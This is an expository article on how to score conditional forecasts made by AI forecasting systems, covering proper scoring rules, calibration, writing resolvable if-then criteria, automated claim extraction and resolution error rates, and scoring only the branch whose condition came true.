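# Scoring conditional and scenario forecasts made by AI systems

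## Conditional forecasts and how probability forecasts are scored

A conditional forecast is a probability for an outcome on the supposition that a stated condition holds. Someone who has to choose between policies, or prepare for several possible futures, often needs this kind of forecast more than a bare prediction. AI forecasters, which are language models equipped to gather evidence and answer with a probability, now supply them on request: Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, lists three companies (FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic) that offer conditional questions as an explicit feature. To score such an answer is to compare it with what later happened and give it a number. A typical answer might read:

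> If the export ban is lifted by 30 June, the price will fall below $80 by 31 December; otherwise it probably will not.

The condition, X, is the event after "if", which here is the end of the ban by 30 June. The outcome, Y, is a price below $80 by 31 December. The condition splits the future into two branches, and the answer contains a forecast of Y for each. Suppose the forecaster thinks Y is 70% likely if the ban ends by 30 June and 10% likely if it doesn't. Then P(Y given X) = 0.7 and P(Y given not X) = 0.1.

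Answers in this form often leave out a further number, the probability of the condition itself. This forecaster puts it at 0.2. With that number, the probabilities of all four combinations follow by multiplication:

| | Price falls below $80 | Price does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban ends by 30 June | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Ban stays | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Total | 0.22 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

The overall probability of a price fall is therefore 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.22. A fall is unlikely if the ban stays, but that branch still contributes more than a third of the total because it is four times as likely as the other.

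Without the 0.2, nobody can fill in the table. If r is the probability that the ban ends, the overall probability of a price fall is 0.7r + 0.1(1 − r), or 0.1 + 0.6r, which ranges from 0.1 (the ban is sure to stay) to 0.7 (the ban is sure to end). Two forecasters could both agree with the quoted sentence while one, with r = 0.9, gives a price fall a 64% chance and the other, with r = 0.05, gives it a 13% chance. A reader therefore learns very little from the sentence about whether to expect cheaper goods by December.

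### The Brier score and the log score

The methods for scoring conditional answers build on those for plain forecasts, which have no "if". In the forecaster's plain forecast of a price fall, the stated probability p is 0.22. The outcome x is 1 if the price falls and 0 if it does not.

The Brier score is (p − x)², the squared distance between forecast and outcome, and lower is better. If the price falls, the forecast of 0.22 scores (0.22 − 1)² = 0.608. If it does not, the forecast scores 0.22² = 0.048. The score is named after Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau, whose 1950 paper, *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added up the squared distances for every possible category, including both "rain" and "no rain", so the original score runs from 0 to 2. The single-event version now in common use is half of that and runs from 0 to 1.

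The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Higher is better, and the best possible score is 0. The same forecast scores ln 0.22 = −1.514 if the price falls and ln 0.78 = −0.248 if it does not. Some authors flip the sign so that lower is better. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that the literature contains both conventions, so it is worth checking the direction before comparing published figures.

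| Stated probability of a fall | Brier, price falls | Log, price falls | Brier, no fall | Log, no fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.980 | −4.605 | 0.000 | −0.010 |
| 0.10 | 0.810 | −2.303 | 0.010 | −0.105 |
| 0.22 | 0.608 | −1.514 | 0.048 | −0.248 |
| 0.70 | 0.090 | −0.357 | 0.490 | −1.204 |

The two scores differ most on confident mistakes. Suppose a forecaster gives the price a one in a hundred chance of falling, and it falls. If the forecaster had said one in a thousand, the Brier score would rise only from 0.980 to 0.998, while the log score would drop from −4.6 to −6.9. A forecast of zero probability for something that then happens scores 1 under the Brier score and minus infinity under the log score. The LessWrong wiki's entry on *Scoring Rules* says this severity may lead forecasters to err on the side of caution. The same entry classes all the scores used by Metaculus, an online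 forecasting platform, as types of log score.

### Why honesty gives the best expected score

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster who reports a real belief can expect a score at least as good as any other report would bring. It is strictly proper if every other report brings a worse one. The proof for the Brier score takes a few lines. Let q be the forecaster's real probability and p the reported one. By the forecaster's own lights the event happens with probability q, for a score of (1 − p)², and fails to happen with probability 1 − q, for a score of p². The expected score is

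q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Mitchell and Ferro give the middle expression in *Proper Scoring Rules for Interval Probabilistic Forecasts*, and completing the square yields the last one. The term q(1 − q) does not depend on the report. The term (p − q)² is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so only the honest report minimises the expected score.

The formula also gives the amount by which a misreport worsens the expected score. The forecaster who believes the probability is 0.22 expects a Brier score of 0.22 × 0.78 = 0.1716 if they report 0.22. Reporting 0 raises the expected score to 0.22, and reporting 0.5 raises it to 0.25. Small misreports have little effect, and reporting 0.25 adds less than 0.001.

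The log score is also strictly proper. Its expected value is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p), whose slope in p is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p). For any q between 0 and 1, the slope is positive when p < q, zero when p = q, and negative when p > q, so the expected score is highest when the forecaster honestly reports q.

Even a reasonable-looking change to a scoring rule can easily make it improper. Using the plain distance |p − x| instead of the squared distance changes the expected score to p + q − 2pq. For q = 0.22 this is 0.22 + 0.56p, which is lowest at p = 0, so a forecaster who believes there is a 22% chance that the price will fall gets the best expected score by reporting 0. Mitchell and Ferro point out that under this rule the best report is 0 for every belief below one half and 1 for every belief above it.

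The answer format can cause a similar problem even when the underlying score is sound. Suppose a forecaster must choose among the bands 0–10%, 10–50% and 50–100%, and the evaluator applies the Brier score to the midpoint of the chosen band. If the forecaster believes the probability is 15%, the honest choice is the middle band, whose midpoint is 30%. But 15% is closer to 5%, the midpoint of the lowest band, so the lowest band has the better expected score. Mitchell and Ferro prove that midpoint scoring is proper only if the bands are equally wide.

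Evaluators also often express a score relative to that of a reference forecast, such as one that always states the base rate, the share of cases in which the event happens. Jolliffe and Stephenson warn in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* that if the evaluator estimates the base rate from the same outcomes used to score the forecasts, the resulting skill score is proper only in the limit of large samples.

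### Calibration and discrimination

Properness concerns what a forecaster should report given a belief. The quality of that belief is a separate matter and has two parts.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events given a 70% probability should happen. Wilks writes in *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts* that calibrated forecasts "mean what they say", so a user can take them at face value. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not.

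Two sets of rain forecasts in Brier's 1950 paper illustrate how calibration and the ability to tell wet days from dry ones can each occur without the other. It rained three times in the first set of ten, so a constant forecast of 30% would have been perfectly calibrated but would not have shown which days were more likely to be wet. On Brier's original double scale, that constant forecast scores 0.42, while the actual forecasts scored 0.19. In the second set, of 85 forecasts, rain followed in 7% of the cases where the forecaster had given it less than 20%, and in only half of those where the forecaster had given it 80% or more. This forecaster could tell wetter occasions from drier ones but was far too confident about the wet ones, and Brier advised adjusting the probability scale.

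The running example shows how much discrimination is worth. Imagine a hundred markets like the one in the example, where the ban ends in 20 and stays in 80, and where prices fall in 14 of the first group and 8 of the second. A forecaster who says 0.22 for every market is calibrated and averages a Brier score of 0.1716. Another waits until July, sees which bans have ended, and says 0.7 or 0.1 accordingly. That forecaster is equally well calibrated and averages 0.114. The general relation, for forecasts grouped by stated probability, is

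average Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + b(1 − b),

where b is the overall frequency of the event, the calibration error is the average squared gap between stated probability and observed frequency, and discrimination is the variance of the observed frequencies between groups. In the example the calibration error is zero for both forecasters, b(1 − b) is 0.1716, and the discrimination of the July forecaster is 0.0576.

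The last term depends only on the questions. If only 5% of events happen, a constant forecast of 5% scores 0.0475, which would be excellent on questions where half the events happen. Jolliffe and Stephenson also prove that no proper score that averages over separate forecasts can give every constant forecast the same expected result, so there is no universal zero point for skill. Scores from different question sets are therefore hard to compare without adjusting for difficulty.

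Measuring calibration also takes many forecasts. Wilks describes how the meteorologist Edward Epstein interpreted the rain probabilities that the US Weather Bureau made official nationwide in 1965. Before seeing any track record, Epstein believed that when a forecast stated a 50% chance of rain, the real chance could be anywhere from 20% to 80%. Ten such forecasts, with rain after five of them, would have narrowed the standard deviation of that belief only from about 0.15 to 0.11.

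### Three things called hedging

People accuse forecasters of hedging for quite different reasons, and only some of them are a fault.

Verbal qualifiers such as "probably", "could" and "may well" make a forecast vague, because they leave open what would count against it. In the running example, "probably will not" means a 90% chance that the price stays up, but a reader could as easily take it to mean 60%. Vagueness differs from uncertainty, which a number expresses exactly.

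A forecaster who says 50% about a coin toss may sound evasive but has reported everything there is to know. Under a strictly proper score, 50% is the best report only for someone who believes it. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.9 but reports 0.5 worsens their expected Brier score by 0.16.

The technical literature mostly uses "hedging" to mean strategic misreporting. In 1950 Brier wrote of forecasters "hedging" or "playing the system", since it is often easier to work out how a forecast will affect the score than to analyse the weather. Jolliffe and Stephenson take their definition from Epstein and Murphy's 1967 paper, *A Note on Probability Forecasts and "Hedging"*. They say that a forecaster hedges whenever the stated probability differs from the believed one, and that a score is proper if hedging cannot improve the forecaster's expected score. *The impenetrable hedge* (Jolliffe,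 2008) uses the word in the same way, though Jolliffe concedes in *Playing the score*, a talk to meteorologists, that it has a variety of definitions.

Strategic hedging can make a forecaster sound more confident than they are. Under the plain-distance score above, a forecaster who believes an event has a 22% chance gets the best expected score by answering a flat "no". We cannot simply read off the belief behind an AI system's answer, so the practical concern is whether the scoring method gives some other answer a better expected score than the honest one, including an answer that scores better because it is loosely worded.

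### Where AI forecasters stand on ordinary questions

On plain questions, the best AI systems are now about level with very good human forecasters. The cleanest evidence comes from FutureEval, a series of Metaculus tournaments in which bots and professional forecasters answer the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question (two-sided p = 0.935). If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time.

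Metaculus computes this head-to-head score on a yes/no question as 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two teams' probabilities for what happened. A lead of 0.26 points is equivalent to one team giving the actual outcome a probability of 0.700 and the other giving it 0.698. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20.03 points, which corresponds to probabilities of 0.700 and 0.573. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports that their lead had fallen to 1.25 points by spring 2026, with a 95% interval from a bot lead of 2.37 to a professional lead of 4.87.

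The two teams may still differ in skill even though this result does not distinguish them, and the result applies only to a selected group of bots. A team of all 274 bots in the summer round trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, and professionals took the top four places in the individual ranking.

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Some of its questions are generated from data series such as share prices, and others come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In spring 2026 the superforecasters still led clearly on the market questions, with a Brier score of about 0.039 against 0.059 for the best AI, according to figures in Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models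 have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, placed a system from Cassi AI above the superforecaster median on those questions. It found systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected within weeks. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts in the comparison date from July 2024 and came from individuals who worked largely alone and updated little, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams and revise their forecasts. The AI systems answered different, later questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. The institute says this extrapolation grows less reliable with time, and it planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. The objection is sound for ForecastBench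 but does not apply to FutureEval, where the humans make new forecasts each season. Good Judgment also cited Metaculus's professionals as still leading "by a large margin", but neither of the 2026 rounds supports that.

These results don't show how well the same systems make conditional forecasts. Both contests score plain forecasts, and a plain forecast can be right even when the conditional probabilities behind it are wrong. In the example, the ban has a 0.2 probability of ending, and the probability of a price fall is 0.7 if it ends and 0.1 if it doesn't, which gives 0.22 overall. Conditional probabilities of 0 and 0.275 would also give 0.22, but they would mean that ending the ban rules out a price fall. A forecaster who believed this would get the same Brier and log scores on the plain question as the forecaster in the example.

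Plain questions can also let a model copy a market price instead of making its own forecast. Good Judgment notes that when the ForecastBench team showed GPT-4.5 the market prices, the model's forecasts correlated with them at 0.994. Most conditional questions have no price to copy because, as Alexander observes, prediction markets have been slow to offer them. Alexander also reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year before the November 2026 essay.

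## Making an if-then answer resolvable

Nobody can score the export-ban answer as it stands, because two careful readers could disagree about whether the ban had ended or the price had fallen. Resolution criteria, the written rules that settle such questions, have to name the event, any threshold, a deadline and a source. An if-then answer needs criteria for both the condition and the outcome, a rule about their order in time, and a definition of "otherwise".

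The guidelines in Metaculus' *question writing* call for exact units, dates and time zones. They also include the psychologist Philip Tetlock's test of whether a clairvoyant could say definitively if the criteria were met. "Will the ban be lifted?" fails this test. A clairvoyant might see a minister announce the end of the ban in May, a decree take effect in July and the first ship leave in September, and not know which of these counts as lifting it. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, a guide for the company's customers, gives the similar example of "Will Waymo expand to London?", where "expand" could mean a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger. The guide recommends naming the document that would prove the event and putting the deadline in the question itself, so that the date isn't lost when the question is copied. Anyone who borrows a question from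 a prediction market should also copy its detailed resolution rules word for word, since a summary tends to omit the edge cases that decide close questions.

### Repairing the example

The original answer was "If the export ban is lifted by 30 June, the price will fall below $80 by 31 December; otherwise it probably will not."

In the condition "if the export ban is lifted", "lifted" could refer to an announcement, a decree or the first shipment. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, describe a model that missed this kind of distinction. When asked without news whether tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June, it correctly answered no, with 0.85 confidence. After reading headlines that tariffs were "likely" to rise that far, it switched to yes, although the question required the tariffs to be in force by the deadline. The condition therefore becomes "a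 decree repealing the export ban is in force", and the source is the government's official gazette.

The deadline lacks a year and a time zone, and "by" is ambiguous. If the government repeals the ban in March and restores it in May, it has lifted the ban by 30 June, but the ban is in force on that day. Checking whether the ban is in force at 23:59 UTC on 30 June 2027 resolves all three problems.

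In the outcome, "the price" could be a spot or a futures price, at the close or at any moment of the day. "Fall below $80 by 31 December" could mean that the price drops below $80 at least once, or that it is below $80 on the last day. The first is at least as likely as the second, so the forecaster needs to know which is meant before answering 0.7. Suppose the outcome is that the exchange reports at least one daily closing price below $80 per tonne by that date.

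The criteria also need a rule about the order of events. As written, a price that dips to $79 in April and then recovers would count in favour of the "lifted" branch even if the ban ended only in June. The outcome window should open on 1 July, after the condition's deadline, in both branches. If it opened on the day the ban ended, a repeal in March would give the price nine months to fall, compared with six in the other branch, and part of the gap between 0.7 and 0.1 would come from that difference in length. A fixed window would still miss the effect of a March repeal if traders reacted at once and the price recovered before July.

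"Otherwise" could mean that the ban stays all year or only that it is still in place on 30 June. Defining it as every case in which the condition is false covers all the remaining outcomes, including a repeal in September and a partial repeal. The last fix is to replace "will" and "probably will not" with probabilities.

| Part | Loose wording | Resolvable wording |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | the export ban is lifted by 30 June | A decree repealing the ban for all the goods it covers is in force at 23:59 UTC on 30 June 2027, according to the official gazette |
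| Outcome | the price will fall below $80 by 31 December | The exchange's closing price is below $80 per tonne on at least one trading day from 1 July to 31 December 2027 |
| Otherwise | otherwise | Every case in which the condition is false, including a later or partial repeal |
| Probabilities | will; probably will not | 0.2 for the condition; 0.7 for the outcome if it is true, 0.1 if it is false |

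The forecaster should confirm the numbers after the repairs, because each repair changes the event being forecast. FutureSearch also suggests an easy check on the wording, which is to read the model's rationale and treat the criteria as too loose if the rationale is about what the question means rather than what will happen.

### Partial, late and disputed conditions

Suppose the government repeals the ban for raw materials but keeps it for finished goods. Under the repaired criteria the condition is false. Under the original sentence an evaluator could go either way, and the forecaster's Brier score depends heavily on the choice:

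| Evaluator's reading of the partial repeal | Forecast scored | Brier, price falls | Brier, no fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ban has ended | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| The ban has not ended | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.01 |

An author who expects a partial repeal can set a threshold, such as goods that made up at least 90% of the affected trade by value, or add a third branch with its own probability. Either works if the author chooses it beforehand. Giving partial credit afterwards is a weaker substitute, and the amount of credit can noticeably change a track record. The annual State of AI Report grades its own past predictions and had counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses by 2026. Its success rate is 48% if partial hits count for nothing and 57% if each counts as half a hit.

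A decree that takes effect on 1 July, one day late, also makes the condition false. The evaluator then scores the 0.1, even though the price will probably behave much as it would have after a repeal on 30 June. The forecaster can allow for this when setting the probability for the "otherwise" branch. Suppose late repeals make up a tenth of the cases in that branch, and the price has a 60% chance of falling after one. A forecaster who thinks the chance is 10% if the ban stays all year should then report 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.15 for the branch.

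A condition with a date range can also be ambiguous if the event is already under way when the range begins. For *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents write 1,499 questions in autumn 2025. One is whether at least three US states will pay to keep national parks open if a federal shutdown "occurs" between 15 October and 31 December. A shutdown began on 1 October and lasted into November, and the word "occurs" leaves it unclear whether that shutdown counts. "Is in effect on any day between" would have made this clear. The question also has no "otherwise" clause, so a forecaster can't tell what happens to the forecast if there is no shutdown.

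Some disputes over how a question should resolve arise only after the facts are known. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) describes a case from Polymarket, a prediction market where holders of a crypto token vote on contested results. Traders staked over $200 million on whether Volodymyr Zelenskyy would wear a suit before July 2025. He wore a dark jacket, shirt and trousers to a NATO summit. The voters decided that this was not a suit, and the losing traders complained that the interpretation was subjective.

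The outcome of a conditional forecast can influence the ruling on whether its condition was met. Suppose a forecaster gives a 0.7 probability that the price will fall if the ban ends and 0.1 if it stays, and officials then stop enforcing the ban in June but never repeal it. If the price falls, the forecaster can argue that the ban had in effect ended and claim a score of 0.09. If the price holds, the forecaster can argue that the ban was still law and claim 0.01. A forecaster who had said 1 and 0 could use the same arguments to claim a perfect score either way.

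The remedy is to rule on the condition on 1 July, before anyone can know how the price will move. Evaluators who wait until January and ask a model to search only for older articles get weaker protection. Karkar and Chopra used such a date filter and still found later articles in the results, some of which revealed the answer.

### Asking for fields or extracting claims

An evaluator can ask the forecaster for a structured answer in advance, or take free prose and extract the claims afterwards.

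FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* documents a working version of the structured approach. The user enters the outcome and the condition separately. For a yes/no outcome, the service returns `probability_given_condition` and `probability_given_not_condition`, which would be 0.7 and 0.1 in the running example, with one rationale for both. It forecasts the two branches together because separate runs might give inconsistent forecasts. For numeric and date questions, it returns a range of percentiles for each branch. The format has no field for the probability of the condition, so the 0.2 would need a separate question. For conditions the user controls, such as which supplier to choose, FutureSearch has another function that treats the choice as an intervention.

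Users still have to write the criteria into the condition themselves, because putting a condition in a separate field doesn't make it checkable. One of FutureSearch's sample conditions is that US export controls on computing power "tighten further during 2026", with no threshold or source. Another concerns the real motive behind a government restriction, which officials may never disclose.

Benchmarks often impose structure through the prompt. A prompt in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) requires the model to give a probability for each listed outcome and no other, without renaming any, in a fixed data format. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) supplies the exact event, the measurement source and the resolution date, and warns that a forecast of the wrong quantity scores zero. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) also structures the reasoning by having the model state a base probability and then list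 its adjustments for the situation. The paper reports better forecasts and a clearer record of where each number came from.

Extraction is still necessary for essays, old reports and any answer that nobody planned to score. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) sets three requirements for a good extractor. The original text must imply each extracted claim, the claims together must cover everything checkable, and no claim may lose context that would change the verdict on it. If-then sentences are especially likely to lose such context. An extractor that returns only "the price will fall below $80 by 31 December" drops the condition. If the ban stays and the price does not fall below $80, a checker will mark that claim false, even though the forecaster gave a fall only a 10% chance in that case and deserves a good score.

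Metropolitansky and Larson's extractor, Claimify, first discards sentences with nothing to check, then looks for ambiguity, and only then splits sentences into claims. It accepts a reading of an ambiguous sentence only if a group of readers would probably agree on it. Otherwise it labels the sentence "Cannot be disambiguated" and discards the whole sentence, including any clear parts. This avoids inventing a forecast, but it would also let a forecaster escape scoring by writing ambiguously.

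Extractors also make mistakes when they don't abstain. *evaluating what 2026 looks like so far* (2025) describes a test of OpenAI's o3-mini on a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, wrote in 2021. The model merged separate predictions about the size, cost and training time of future systems into one, missed other predictions, and gave a passage about Chinese plans for Taiwan a 2030 deadline that isn't in the scenario. In an if-then answer, merging predictions could combine the condition with the outcome, and an invented deadline could move the forecast into the wrong branch.

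The number of claims can also vary from run to run. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer gave GPT-4o the same newspaper article by Isaac Asimov several times, with settings meant to make its output repeatable, and got 6 to 17 predictions. The later o1 model was steadier, at 12 to 17. An average score means little if the set of forecasts behind it changes this much. Scores can also depend heavily on the extraction method. *Pitwall* (2026) describes a system that writes motor-racing briefings. Its pattern-matching extractor found at most two claims in texts that contained 4 to 15, so the accuracy scores were either 0 or a meaningless 1. A language-model extractor found 8 to 15 claims per text and gave scores from 0.78 to 1.

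When the evaluator can choose, it is better to ask the forecaster to fill in fields than to extract them from its prose afterwards, because the forecaster can specify what "lifted" means, while an extractor would have to infer it.

### Measured error rates

Bosse and colleagues offer the best evidence on automated question writing and resolution. Their agents researched topics on the web, drafted questions and kept only those that other agents rated highly for quality, clarity and resolvability. Months later, three copies of a Gemini 3 Pro agent resolved the questions, and Claude Opus 4.5 settled any disagreements. An expert forecaster checked a random sample of 100 questions by hand.

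Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, tested three cheaper or older models on questions from the exchange Kalshi, giving each the same search results. Wen and colleagues picked Polymarket questions that traders had disputed and asked five models to reproduce the final ruling from information available before the vote. *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (2026) reports figures on text labelling by a recent model, Claude Sonnet 5, which marked news sentences that cite prediction-market odds.

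| Task | Test | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Writing questions | Bosse and colleagues: 100 questions | 3 needed annulling |
| Extracting predictions | *evaluating what 2026 looks like so far*: o3-mini returned 29, a person found 33 | 6 of the 29 invalid |
| Labelling citations of odds | *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*: audit of 303 items | 1.3% of positive labels wrong |
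| Resolving generated questions | Bosse and colleagues: the same 100 | 4 wrong |
| Resolving Kalshi questions | Kota: 1,189 questions | 16.6% wrong for the best method |
| Resolving disputed questions | Wen and colleagues: 259 questions | 10.4% differed from the ruling for the best model |

These figures measure different things. The 1.3% comes from an audit of items the model had flagged, so it leaves out any citations the model missed. The disputed Polymarket questions are a selection of hard cases, and the rulings on them are not always right. From a sample of 100, Bosse and colleagues estimate that 3.9% of their questions need annulling (95% interval 1.1% to 8.4%). Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions, so the automated question writer is probably no worse than human ones.

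All these rates are for single events, and Bosse and colleagues leave conditional questions to future work. An if-then answer needs two correct resolutions, one for the condition and one for the outcome. If each has a 4.9% chance of error, the paper's estimate for its resolver, and the errors are independent, about 9.6% of answers will have at least one error. An error about the condition is also more serious, because the evaluator then scores the wrong branch.

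Resolvers have particular trouble showing that something did not happen. In an example from Bosse and colleagues, Gemini agents gave the wrong answer on whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list, because finding no news of the additions proved little about such an obscure matter. In one of Kota's cases, all ten search results about a stock index were forecasts from before the period in question, and all three models wrongly answered that the index had not passed 6,699.99. The same mistake about an export ban would put the forecast in the "otherwise" branch, so a resolver needs separate answers for "the ban did not end" and "I found no evidence".

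### Fixing the reading in advance

Language models are useful judges because they can recognise equivalent answers. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) uses one so that "FBI" and "Federal Bureau of Investigation" count as the same answer. The same flexibility means a judge can apply one reading of an unclear sentence without reporting that other readings exist.

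Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, note that models often commit to a single interpretation without saying so. According to *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), models can recognise an ambiguous query when asked whether it is ambiguous, but otherwise rarely mention it. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, add that models can hide borderline cases by forcing them into a crisp label. A judge that did this would score the partial repeal as a plain yes or no, and readers of the score would not know that it had chosen an interpretation.

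Models can misread a question even when its criteria are clear. One question in Kota's set asked whether "Star" would appear on a Taylor Swift album. Under the rules, this meant the word in the lyrics, but one model took it to mean a performer called Star. Added evidence can also change how a model reads a question. A model in Karkar and Chopra's study was asked whether applications to MATS would open in March. It first correctly took MATS to be an academic programme, but after reading news articles, it took MATS to be the Mid-America Trucking Show.

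The parser should therefore fix the meaning of the answer before it sees any evidence about the outcome, and the evaluator should store a dated copy of that version. If the forecaster is still available, the parser can ask what an unclear phrase means. *Articulating Assumptions in AI-Generated Scientific Analyses through Task Decomposition* (2026) describes a data-analysis procedure in which the model quotes the unclear phrase, explains why it matters and offers two readings, and the user chooses one before the model writes any code. For the export ban, the parser would ask whether "otherwise" includes a repeal in September. If nobody can answer, the parser can list every reading with its own claim, much as Saparina and Lapata train models to do, and the evaluator can choose a reading or set the forecast aside while the outcome is still unknown.

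Using several resolvers helps, but only a little if they make the same mistakes. In Kota's test, three models were each right about 82% of the time. Their majority vote would have been right 91% of the time if their errors had been independent, but it was right only 82.9% of the time because they tended to fail on the same questions. Disagreement was more useful as a warning sign. Unanimous answers were right 88% of the time and split votes only 58%, so it makes sense to send split votes to a person. Bosse and colleagues' Gemini agents disagreed more often when their prompts differed, so it may help to vary the prompts as well as the models.

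Letting the resolvers debate did not help. The version of Kota's system with debate was right only 76% of the time, but its accuracy must already have been about 76% before the debate, because 45 answers went from right to wrong during it and 43 went from wrong to right. The paper's counts therefore don't support Kota's claim that accuracy dropped because confident models talked others out of correct answers.

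Better drafting won't remove the need for a dispute procedure. Wen and colleagues gave models the rules of 1,098 Polymarket questions, half of which traders later disputed, and asked whether each one had been disputed. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Some cases will stay unclear, and the evaluator needs a rule for annulling them. Models may apply such a rule too rarely. On their own, the three Gemini agents in Bosse and colleagues' study would have annulled none of the 1,499 questions. With the tiebreaker, the system annulled five, although the hand-checked sample suggests that about fifty should have been annulled. A workable rule for the export ban would be to annul the forecast if, on 1 July, the resolvers and a human reviewer cannot agree from the gazette whether the condition holds.

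The rule for annulling unclear cases must not depend on the price. Suppose the ban appears to have ended in 100 markets, but 20 of these cases are unclear, and prices fall in 70% of both the clear and the unclear cases. If the evaluator annuls all the unclear cases, prices fall in 56 of the remaining 80, so the best report is still 0.7. If the evaluator annuls an unclear case only when the price does not fall, this removes six cases, and prices fall in 70 of the other 94. The best report is then 0.745, and a forecaster who honestly reports 0.7 scores worse than one who has learned how the evaluator treats unclear cases.

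## Scoring the branch whose condition came true

On 1 July, the evaluator rules on whether the export ban has ended. If it has, the evaluator treats the 0.7 as an ordinary forecast of a price fall and gives it a Brier or log score in January. The evaluator annuls the 0.1, which was conditional on the ban staying, because there will be no outcome to compare it with. If the ban has stayed, the evaluator scores the 0.1 and annuls the 0.7.

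Scoring only the branch whose condition came true is the standard way to score conditional forecasts, and it works for any number of branches. For example, FutureSearch shows its customers three forecasts of the same restoration date, each assuming a different cause. An evaluator would score only the forecast that assumed the actual cause.

### Called-off bets

The rule is older than forecasting tournaments: the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti compared conditional statements to bets that can be called off. Baratgin's *Discovering Early de Finetti Writings on Trivalent Theory of Conditionals* describes the comparison. Someone who bets on "if X, then Y" wins when both happen and loses when X happens without Y. If X does not happen, the bet is off. De Finetti therefore gave such statements a third truth value, "void", besides true and false. This was the first step in his account of conditional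 probability, which he presented at the Institut Henri Poincaré in Paris and published in 1937.

The bet also shows where the number 0.7 comes from. Suppose a ticket costs p dollars and pays $1 if the price falls, and the seller refunds the p dollars if the ban stays. The forecaster gives a 0.14 chance to the ban ending and the price falling, and a 0.06 chance to the ban ending and the price holding up. The expected profit is

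0.14(1 − p) − 0.06p = 0.14 − 0.20p,

which is zero when p = 0.7. In general the fair price is P(X and Y) divided by P(X), the textbook definition of P(Y given X). The 0.72 and 0.08 from the other branch never enter the calculation because the refund cancels them.

Prediction markets that offer conditional questions have to make these refunds, and Alexander says this nuisance is one reason few markets have tried such questions.

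### Conditional pairs on Metaculus

Metaculus forecasters compete for points, so there is no money to refund. In February 2023, the site launched "conditional pairs" (Metaculus, 2023). A pair joins two existing yes/no questions, a "parent" (the condition) and a "child" (the outcome). Forecasters give one probability for the child if the parent resolves yes and another if the parent resolves no.

In the launch example, the parent was whether the search engine Bing would have a 5% market share by March 2024, and the child was whether the market value of Alphabet, Google's owner, would be below $1 trillion by 2025. The Metaculus community put the child at 56% if Bing reached 5% and at 44% if it did not. Metaculus explains that if Bing did not reach 5% and Alphabet's value still fell below $1 trillion, it would score only the 44%, as it would an ordinary 44% forecast on a question that resolved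 yes. The log score would be ln 0.44 = −0.82, regardless of the forecast for the other branch.

Metaculus users had been doing something similar by hand. In 2020 the research group Ought posted four pairs of separate questions, which amanda@ought announced in *Possible Worlds Series*. One pair covered the level of the S&P 500 share index on 1 January 2021, first if Donald Trump won re-election and then if he did not. Trump lost, so there was no outcome to compare with forecasts on the first question.

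Metaculus later allowed numerical and date outcomes too, though the parent must still be a yes/no question. Metaculus' *Conditional Cup* (2023) was a tournament made up entirely of conditional questions. It ran from October 2023 to the end of 2024, with one new question a week and about 60 in all. Entrants had to forecast both branches of each question.

### Why the honest report is still best

Annulment leaves half of every answer unscored, but forecasters cannot game this as long as their forecasts have no influence on whether the condition comes true.

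Take the "ban ends" branch alone. Let r be the forecaster's probability for the condition, q the believed probability of a price fall if the ban ends, and p the reported one. If the ban stays, the forecaster gets some fixed result c that does not depend on p. The expected Brier score is

r × [(p − q)² + q(1 − q)] + (1 − r) × c.

The bracket is the expected score from the proof for plain forecasts. Multiplying it by r and adding (1 − r)c does not move its minimum, so p = q is still a best report, and the only one if r is above zero. The same argument works for any strictly proper rule, not just the Brier score.

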